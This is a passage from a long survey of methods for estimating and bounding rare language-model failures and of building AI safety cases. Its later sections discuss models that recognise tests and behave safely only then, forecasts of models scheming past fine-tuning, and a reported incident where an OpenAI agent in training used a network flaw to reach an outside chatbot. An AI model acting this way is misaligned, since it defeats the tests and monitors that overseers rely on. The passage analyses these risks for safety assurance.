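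The "30×" in the title describes a narrower task than estimating a failure rate. The researchers selected requests that Qwen 3 4B had never complied with in 100 attempts. The method then had to identify which of these the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts. It matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. This does not show that its estimates are accurate, because a method could sort requests perfectly even if all its estimates were ten times too low. The researchers' method also beat importance sampling, but the version they compared lacked the refinements that Angell and colleagues use to bring the substitute closer to the original. Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line was observed in one pair of models and may not hold for others.

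Reichherzer and colleagues need to measure failures at only one blend. They count the failures there and use the probability of each failing answer to calculate how fast it would become rarer as the blend moved towards the original model. The average of these rates gives the slope of the line. With 1,024 graded answers per blend, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. The two worst estimates were five times too high and eight times too low. When the substitute missed many of the real failures, this method was usually much closer than importance sampling. However, it fails if the line bends between the blend and the original model.

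### Reaching rarer events

The hardest test so far involves harmless events whose probabilities researchers can establish independently. Yang and colleagues trained substitutes for two small models to produce more than 300 such events, such as the appearance of a particular token, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. On the smaller model, 95% of estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to show that a system meets a limit when its true failure probability is close to that limit.

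*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from statistical physics to study how often a tiny model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. The method cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. The researchers repeat this with rules that favour difficult text more or less strongly, then correct for the bias the rules introduce. The paper's conference summary reports that 8 million generated stories were enough to study properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion.

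Direct counting cannot check that figure. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some of the estimates for the rarest events changed by nearly 100%, though they think the order of magnitude is right. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare event, as reading difficulty does, and a yes-or-no failure such as a deleted database doesn't provide one. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events known to be rarer than about one in 100,000, it never found any.

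In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a substitute. They devote more of the sampling budget to partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. This method could still undersample failures that begin like normal answers.

### Forecasting the worst query

All these methods estimate the risk of requests that a developer already has. After release, users will send many others, some riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small sample to forecast the risk of the riskiest of these requests. It applies extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record.

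They start with each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line once ψ is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit this line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n should exceed is then

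ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast can rise quickly. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, p has gone from an exponent of −6 to −4, so a tenfold increase in rarity has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. The line applies the same factor for each further tenfold increase.

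| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The main experiment used 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models were two versions of Claude and the base models they came from. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating an answer. That probability doesn't cover any other way of giving the same information.

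Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

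In a smaller test, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for useful information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. Jones and colleagues also forecast whether any of up to 90,000 sets of instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points on questions for which no instruction in the test had pushed the model past 50%.

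Jones and colleagues forecast failures over more queries than they tested, but they assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and they exclude attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The largest deployments they simulated were about 1,000 times the size of the test. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

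### When the forecast is too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains mathematically why these forecasts are inaccurate, splitting the difference between the forecast and the actual worst score into four parts.

| Part | Cause | Usual effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rank term | random variation in the top test scores and in the worst deployment score | too high |
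| Curvature term | the true curve bends away from the line | too high if extreme scores are rarer than the line predicts, too low if they are more common |
| Occupancy term | a rare, high-risk kind of query is missing from the test | too low |
| Remainder | the scores don't follow the assumed pattern | either |

For almost any practical test size, the rank term makes the forecast too high on average. Random scatter among the ten points tends to make the scores seem to rise faster with the number of queries than they do. An overestimate may delay a safe release, but it doesn't lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

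The occupancy term can more than cancel this margin. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, dangerous tasks made up about 0.15% of the distribution, so a test would contain 0.15 of them on average and a deployment about three. The test therefore had an 86% chance of including none, and the deployment had a 95% chance of including at least one. A line fitted only to ordinary tasks provides no information about the dangerous ones, however well it fits.

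Even a perfect forecast would be too low for the worst of n queries about 63% of the time, because it predicts the score that one query in n exceeds, and the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds this score is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time because they tended to overestimate this score. A developer who wants a 95% chance that all of 90,000 queries score below the forecast would need to extend the line to about 1.75 million queries, and even then the line would have to be correct.

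Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly divide a pool of tasks into a small test and a larger simulated deployment, use the test to forecast failures in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. Their first version often made the model predictable by making it fail more, so they blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk of failure on a task.

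One experiment applied training for predictability to a small language model that had to keep a one-word password secret. A few specially optimised attacks were mixed in with ordinary attempts to extract the password. The training reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 20 for ordinary safety training on the same tasks. Both reduced the risk of a leak about equally, but training for predictability changed the model's other behaviour less than one-hundredth as much.

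In the second experiment, a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Its average performance improved by 27%, and its worst-case loss fell by more than two-thirds. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training. After a further statistical correction to the forecasts, the reduction was 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

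Both experiments were small, and the researchers had built the rare danger into the training tasks. The password test used new passwords, but training had included attacks of the same kind. The remedy therefore offers little protection against kinds of failure that nobody has thought to include in training.

### Why a forecast is not a bound

A high-probability bound has a known error rate, δ, for every system that meets its assumptions. Jones and colleagues' forecasts succeeded 86% of the time on particular models and substances, but that record doesn't limit the chance that a forecast for a new model will be wrong. Distribution-free calibration could turn a record of past errors into a guarantee, but only if the new model's error were exchangeable with the old ones. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis of real chatbot conversations gives reason to doubt that it would be, because the shape of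 the extremes varied widely with the type of score and the size of the test.

Researchers judge a forecast by how close it is to the truth in either direction, whereas an upper bound has to be at or above the truth. Wu and Hilton scored their estimates with a formula that penalizes underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low incurs a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high a penalty of 1.4. The formula breaks down when the estimate is zero, which is common for rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scores that avoid this flaw and let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates. Such scores help a developer choose between methods, but they don't turn the chosen method's output into a bound.

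A forecast can still justify delaying a release. If a test of 1,000 queries suggests that the worst of 100,000 queries will cause a failure once in 60 attempts, the developer has good reason to investigate before anyone is harmed. A reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because the forecast would also be reassuring if the test queries missed a kind of failure.

### Lower bounds on harm

Nazeri and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. A computer can't explore the whole tree, but the harmful answers it finds are distinct, so their probabilities add up. Harmful answers in the unexplored part can only raise the total, so the sum is a valid lower bound even if the search was poor.

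This bound has no δ because it comes from calculated probabilities rather than a random sample. It does depend on the grader, which in most of the experiments counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, so the result there is a proven bound on the appearance of those terms. The proof also treats an answer as harmful once its opening is harmful, whatever the model adds later.

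In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave a 95% upper limit of 4.9%, about 80,000 times the lower limit. The budget was only 1,000 tokens, and the upper limit corresponds to about 73 short answers, so a laboratory could learn more by sampling than this comparison suggests.

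A lower bound can show that a system is dangerous. If a developer claimed that this prompt led to a harmful answer at most once in a billion uses, the result would disprove the claim. To disprove a claim about all users, critics would also need to know how common the prompt is. If the prompt made up 1 in 1,000 requests, it would add at least 6 in 10 billion to the overall failure rate.

A low lower bound is not evidence of safety. The search returned zero for Phi-4 at the least random setting because it found no harmful answer there. A system that fails half the time would also have a lower bound of zero if the search looked in the wrong part of the tree. Only an upper bound can support a claim that failures are rare enough. An upper bound of one in a million would be hard to establish for the Llama prompt, because it requires three million answers with no harmful ones, and the lower bound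 implies at least an 83% chance that a sample of that size would include one.

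## The chance that the argument behind a bound is wrong

An upper bound on a failure rate is the conclusion of an argument. The chatbot company's bound of 1 in 1,000, for example, depends on the test requests resembling real ones and on the grader recognising every failure. If either assumption is false, the bound may be false too, and neither ε nor δ accounts for that possibility.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. If X is a disaster and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

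P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of disaster (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). Suppose this estimate is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the overall probability of disaster, making it about 1,000 times the report's figure. Even if P(X | A) were zero, the overall probability would still be one in a million.

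Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong hardly changes a reported risk of 10%. It matters when the reported risk is far smaller than the chance of a mistake and the stakes are high enough that an extra one-in-a-million risk is worth worrying about.

### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Critics feared the collider might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. The official *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found "no conceivable danger", because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years, and the Earth, the Sun and other stars have survived them.

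To estimate how often such arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues began with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat the retraction rate as a minimum for the share of papers that are seriously flawed, because serious flaws can go unnoticed.

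Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong despite the danger to patients. Physicists have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, so Ord and colleagues suggest a mistake rate of 1 in 1,000 for a simple calculation. One analysis of the American collider RHIC put the risk of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 3%.

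These comparisons are rough. Biomedical retractions are a poor guide to physics, and a slip in one of 30 steps doesn't necessarily change the conclusion. The history of RHIC provides more direct evidence. In 2005, five years after it started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. If such collisions did destroy planets, every living observer would still be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival alone proves little. They repaired the argument and calculated a limit of one in a trillion per year. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, describes another correction. A team of physicists had calculated a limit of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems in their analysis, they changed the limit to 1 in 50,000. Both corrections fixed mistakes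 by experts, but neither made the collider look more dangerous.

Ord and colleagues started from an acceptable level of harm for the Large Hadron Collider and worked backwards. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs, P(X | not A) · P(not A), must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They stress that the numbers are illustrative, but they saw no justification for assuming a chance that low and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

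*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also argues that the upper bound on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the assessment is flawed. It reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure by itself.

### Where flaws enter

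To make P(A) easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues split an argument into a general theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose. The argument for the chatbot's bound can fail in any of the three.

| Part | Historical failure | Possible failure in the chatbot's test |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it | The model remembers earlier requests, so a fixed failure probability per use does not exist |
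| Model | The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium | The test requests do not resemble real ones |
| Calculation | NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because two pieces of software used different units | A bug in the scoring program discards some failures |

Choosing conservative numbers protects against only some of the ways an argument can be wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo could have used the most pessimistic value for every quantity in their model and still have left out the lithium-7 reaction.

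### Why δ does not cover this doubt

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield et al., 2011) considers a safety system that handles 4,602 test demands without a failure. If the demands are representative and the grader makes no mistakes, the system's developer can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The remaining 1%, δ, covers only the chance that an unsafe system passes by luck when both assumptions hold. It does not cover the chance that either assumption is wrong, and more tests of the same kind leave that chance unchanged.

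Suppose the chatbot company thinks there is a 10% chance that its test requests are unrepresentative, in which case its bound could well be false. With δ at 5%, the chance before testing that the company will end up with a false bound is at most 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. Running 6,905 clean tests instead of 2,995 reduces δ to 0.1%, but the total falls only to 10.1%, and further tests cannot bring it below 10%.

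A theorem gives the bound's failure probability δ, but someone has to estimate the chance that the argument behind the bound is wrong, preferably from how often similar arguments have been wrong. In the image-classifier experiment by Blohm and colleagues, for example, the bounds failed about eight times as often as δ allowed, probably mostly because the samples were unrepresentative.

### The airliner example

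Engineers have the same problem with any system whose required failure rate is too low to confirm by testing. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates it with a passenger on a new type of airliner. Suppose that 90% of newly certified types have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, but the other 10% turn out much worse, at one in 100. For a passenger who knows only that the type is new and certified, the limit on the risk is

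0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about 1 in 1,000. Almost all of this comes from the 10% of types that don't meet the claim. The certified figure contributes less than a ten-thousandth of the total, so improving it makes almost no difference:

| Proved limit for the good 90% (ε) | Limit on the passenger's risk per flight |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 526 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 917 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 991 |
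| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| zero | 1 in 1,000 |

In general, if c is the confidence in the argument and q is the failure probability when the argument is wrong, the limit is c · ε + (1 − c) · q, so it cannot fall below (1 − c) · q. Once ε is a tenth of that floor, reducing ε further lowers the limit by less than 10%, but halving the doubt about the argument from 10% to 5% would halve the passenger's limit.

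Reducing ε from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million clean tests instead of 30,000. If the doubt and the worst case are the same as in the airliner example, those extra tests would lower the limit by about 8%. Checking whether the grader misses failures would probably be a better use of an AI developer's testing budget.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, make the same point about early operation. A lower ε does help eventually, because failure-free use gradually reduces the doubt and moves the limit towards ε.

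The 10% and the one in 100 are illustrations, not measured rates. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, there were 51 accidents in about 38.7 million flights in 2025. If even 1% of those flights had been on types with an accident probability of one in 100 per flight, those flights alone would have caused about 3,900 accidents. These totals don't show how many new types fall short of their certified figures, since most flights are on established types and airlines stop flying types that keep crashing. Certified claims sometimes fail, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini write that wrong claims "seem usually not to be very dangerously wrong". They want companies and regulators to study how often such claims have failed, and how badly.

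### When doubt does not raise the risk

If an assessor knows nothing about the flawed case, the only safe value for q is 1, so the whole doubt counts toward the failure probability. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues prove that someone with a doubt of x about a limit of y can safely use x + y − xy as the failure probability, and that no lower figure is safe without further information. To use 1 in 1,000, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues consider the method too conservative to be practical without some evidence from failure-free operation.

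Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, say that for a limit of one in a million with 90% confidence, the risk per mission is between about zero and about 1 in 10. The doubt widens the range to include this worst case, but it doesn't help estimate where in the range the system's risk lies. Bishop et al. suggest that regulators treat accepted claims as true partly because this is simpler, and partly because nobody wants to defend "gambling with people's lives".

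As the LessWrong post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* explains, someone who learns that an argument is flawed should go back towards the probability they would have given without it. This doesn't always change the estimate. A lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning keeps that chance even if its owner has misunderstood the lottery, because a mistake is no more likely to favour that ticket than any other. But an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can reduce the earlier probability by a factor of at most about 100, however small the number it produces.

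Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil with the end of the world, and holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that the probability is one in a million brings the overall probability to about one in ten million.

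The weakest part of their collider argument is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They never estimate it, and instead ask the collider's defenders to show that it is below 0.15%. It could be many orders of magnitude lower, since a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't create a mechanism for disaster. Their conclusion therefore depends on who should bear the burden of proof when the possible loss is the Earth.

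Developers can often estimate how likely an AI system is to fail if the argument behind its bound is wrong, because comparable systems fail often enough to count the failures. If earlier versions of the chatbot failed once in 200 uses, and the company's only evidence of improvement is the new test, 1 in 200 is a reasonable estimate for the case in which the test is misleading. If there is a 10% chance of that, the estimated failure probability is at least 1 in 2,000, however small ε is, so doubt about the test raises the estimate as well as the worst case.

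### Backup claims

A developer can't eliminate the doubt, but a second argument can limit the damage if the first is wrong. Strigini points out that safety analyses often contain material for a more modest claim, such as "even if my primary claim of 10⁻⁷ were wrong, I could claim 10⁻⁴". If the main claim were certain, this material would be superfluous. Regulators like to see it anyway, and Strigini argues that they are right, because the main claim is never certain. In the airliner example, such a backup replaces one in 100 with 1 in 10,000:

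0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The passenger's limit falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, although nobody has improved the main claim or become more confident in it. The backup helps only until there have been enough flights without an accident to rule out high accident rates without it.

Even a weak backup can lower the limit on risk considerably. With no limit on the flawed case, the passenger's risk could be as high as 1 in 10. Assuming that bad types crash only once in 100 flights lowers that maximum by a factor of 100. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) likewise finds that evidence for "even modest levels of safety" can improve the limits during early operation.

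The backup may also be wrong, so the passenger's risk depends on how reliable it is when the main claim has failed. If it holds in 99% of those cases, and aircraft types that violate both claims crash once in 100 flights, the upper limit on the passenger's risk of a crash is about 1 in 50,000. If nobody can limit the crash rate of those types, the upper limit rises back to about 1 in 1,000.

The two arguments must therefore not share a weakness. A second clean test of the chatbot with the same grader is a poor backup for the first, because both tests would miss any failures the grader can't recognise. For an AI agent that might delete important records, a better backup would be to withhold permission to delete anything. That restriction works even if the test requests were unrepresentative, provided the agent can't get around it.

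Some methods of scoring AI safety cases would penalize a case for including a backup. They treat every claim as necessary, so adding an uncertain one always lowers the score, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) acknowledges.

Giddings and Mangano defended the collider with three arguments, each a backup in case the previous ones failed. They first argued that any black holes it made would decay almost at once. If black holes didn't decay, cosmic rays would have been making stable ones too. Fast-moving neutral black holes could pass through the Earth, but charged ones would get stuck, and the Earth has survived. The collider's black holes could therefore be dangerous only if they quickly lost their charge, which black holes that don't decay probably couldn't do. This second argument is a good backup because it applies in exactly the case where the first fails. In case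 both failed, Giddings and Mangano also showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider the three arguments together much stronger than any one alone.

At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, a weaker claim proved more useful than a stronger one. In the early 1990s, the reactor's software protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. As Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger reliability claim than before. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later tests supported it with high confidence. But at the time it was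 unclear how confident the regulators needed to be, or what they should do about the remaining doubt.

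## Assurance cases for AI and the place of a bound in them

In an assurance case, a developer writes out the whole argument for a system's safety so that reviewers can examine each step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the usual parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out a cyberattack". Evidence is a test result or another record that reviewers can trust. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or smaller claims to a larger one.

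*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a hypothetical developer claims that its language model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer claims that it can detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company switches the model off within one more day. The times add up to seven days only if there are no gaps between the steps, so the developer has to state that there are none in a separate "side-claim".

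Each of the three smaller claims rests on evidence and on a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful rehearsal, and the side-claim is that the rehearsal was like a real emergency.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would undermine a step in the argument. It can contradict a claim, as when records show that past attacks went unnoticed for weeks. It can cast doubt on the evidence, for example if nobody timed the rehearsal properly. Or it can break the link between the evidence and the claim, because even after a perfect rehearsal, executives might refuse to switch off a profitable product in a real emergency. Until the developer resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

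### The claims around one bound

Suppose the chatbot company has run three million tests without a harmful output and wants to release its model to the public. This evidence supports the bound that the harmful-output rate is at most one in a million, with 95% confidence. In the assurance case, the bound is one claim, and it needs six others alongside it to support the larger claim that release poses no unacceptable risk of harmful answers.

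| Further claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The failure definition matches the harm | Experts review a sample of answers that the grader passed | The grader looks for banned terms and passes dangerous advice that avoids them |
| Test cases resemble use | The company draws test cases from real traffic | A new group of users arrives after release |
| The deployed version is the tested one | Records of the weights, settings, filters and tools | A supplier updates the model without notice |
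| The model does not behave differently when tested | Its behaviour is the same in tests and in real work | The model recognises tests |
| The bound allows for users' adaptation | Independent attack campaigns fail | Users share a new trick |
| Monitoring will catch a breach | Staff plant known failures and the monitor finds them | The monitor and the test use the same grader |

Someone must also have decided that one harmful answer in a million is acceptable at the planned scale, which no test can settle.

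The first claim is necessary because the company measured a grader's verdicts, but the release decision concerns harm to people. Engineers call it a substitution when a measurable claim replaces the one that matters. Barrett and colleagues' example also contains a substitution. In it, a developer argues that a novel AI-enabled attack would not cause more than $1 billion of damage in a week, because no earlier novel attack did so in the week after its detection. The researchers point out that the claim covers only financial damage. An attack on a hospital could kill people and cost far less than $1 billion.

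A developer can draw realistic test cases from records of past work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards between training and release. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI replays records of its employees' sessions with Codex, its coding agent, to see how a new model would behave in them. These records are good evidence of how the model would handle employees' coding tasks, but the public will ask it for many other things.

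The claim about versions is hardest to support for companies that build products on someone else's model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that the supplier may change the model outside the product owner's control. The bound would then describe a system the product no longer uses. A supplier can remove this defeater by offering fixed versions, if its customers retest before switching.

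Users adapt as they learn what works, which is a problem even when every test case came from real traffic. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, rewording one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer by a factor of about 300 million. The company could limit its bound to ordinary users, but attackers can also use a publicly released system, so the assurance case would need a separate branch for them. OpenAI looks for misuse across many accounts at once, which can reveal a campaign that would not be visible in any single conversation.

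The other five claims connect the bound to actual use, and monitoring is needed because any of them may stop being true after release. Suppose the chatbot answers a million requests a day, failures are independent, and the monitor raises an alarm when it detects at least five in a day. At the permitted rate of one failure a day, a monitor that detects every failure would raise a false alarm about once in nine months. If the true rate rose tenfold, it would raise the alarm on 97% of days. But a monitor that detects only one failure in ten would detect an average of one a day at the higher rate, and would raise the alarm on only 0.4% of days. If the company built the monitor from the grader it used in the test, the monitor would miss the same failures that the test missed.

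The company also has to act on the alarm. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after 2.5 hours. A chatbot that receives a million requests a day would answer about 100,000 in that time. OpenAI can now stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

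### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a clean test record is poor evidence of how it will behave in use, even if the grader was perfect and the requests were realistic. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the n test cases and always behaves safely on those. Only the remaining (1 − r) · n cases provide information about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If r is 90%, only 300,000 of three million clean tests count, and they support a limit of 1 in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If r is 99.9%, only 3,000 count, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the tests support no limit, and more tests of the same kind don't help.

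This calculation assumes that the unrecognised cases are a representative sample of use. They may not be, because requests about the gravest harms are often the most artificial, and so the easiest for a model to recognise. The company would then learn less about the most serious failures than about others.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that the company's models act on goals their developers didn't intend. It lists as one limitation of the assessment that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The wording implies that Anthropic believes its models have some evaluation awareness but is unsure how much. It does not establish whether models behave worse when they fail to recognise a test, which is what matters for the bound.

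In 2025, Barrett and colleagues had a panel of AI forecasters estimate the probability of a related defeater, that models "scheme and bypass fine-tuning". The panel estimated 19%, the lowest of the eight defeaters it considered; the others ranged from 62% to 73%. But a developer who accepted the 19% and did nothing about the defeater could have at most 81% confidence in a claim that required it to be false.

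Evaluators can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test or intends to cheat. OpenAI assesses how easy its models are to monitor in this way, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Finding no such signs is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because it may have done so without writing it down.

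A developer can also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real work. Before a public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts that its monitors raised while employees were using the model. If the model cut corners more often for employees than in the tests, the tests were misleading. But the comparison works only for misbehaviour that is common enough to show up. If failures occur at a rate of one in a million, a developer will usually find none in either setting and learn nothing from the comparison.

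### How doubts add up

The bound is one of seven components, the same number as in Barrett and colleagues' example. They used the example to study how much confidence a developer can have in a conclusion that depends on several uncertain steps. Their method is Assurance 2.0, from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. A developer first builds an argument in which each conclusion follows logically from the claims below it, then searches for defeaters, and finally judges whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The developer assigns numbers only to an argument that has passed the logical check.

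Assurance 2.0 has two rules for combining them. If the components have confidences P₁ to Pₙ, the product rule gives

P(conclusion) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

and the sum-of-doubts rule gives

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) + … + (1 − Pₙ)]

The sum-of-doubts rule is the union bound, applied to steps of an argument instead of uses of a system. Barrett and colleagues write that both rules assume independent claims, but only the product rule needs that assumption. The sum-of-doubts rule gives a valid lower limit on confidence however the steps are related.

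For illustration, the researchers gave the seven components of the shutdown claim confidences between 60% and 90%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a lower limit of zero. The product rule gives 17%. A reviewer who doesn't know how the doubts are related can conclude only that confidence in the whole claim is between zero and 60%, the confidence in the weakest component. The product is probably too low here, because the same team and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so whatever makes one fail may well make the others fail too.

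Barrett and colleagues then asked how reliable the components would have to be for 95% confidence in the conclusion. If all seven are equally reliable, the sum of doubts requires 1 − 0.05/7, or 99.29%, for each, and the product rule requires the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27%. The two rules almost agree because, when doubts are small, two components rarely fail together by chance.

The chatbot company's bound has a δ of 5%, which before the test counts as a doubt like any other, so the bound alone uses up the whole allowance. Reducing δ to 0.7% would take about 4.9 million clean tests instead of three million, which is probably feasible. But the company also needs 99.3% confidence in each of the six claims, including that the test cases resemble use and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. It could then be wrong on only about one in 140 claims of this kind, and it has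 no theorem that would give it such confidence.

A complete safety case is larger than this fragment. If it had 70 equally reliable components, the sum-of-doubts rule would require more than 99.9% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect that confidence in a realistic cyber case, calculated this way, could easily fall to zero. They add that 95% confidence may be far too low for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

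They also give reasons not to treat this as a general result. Their fragment is a chain in which every claim is necessary, and backup arguments do not raise the score under either rule. Splitting one vague step into five careful ones tends to lower the score, even though it makes the argument better. Bloomfield and Rushby let an assessor correct for this with an adjustment factor, but choosing it is subjective. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether anyone can find practical methods that reach the confidence required for the most serious harms.

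### Where the numbers would come from

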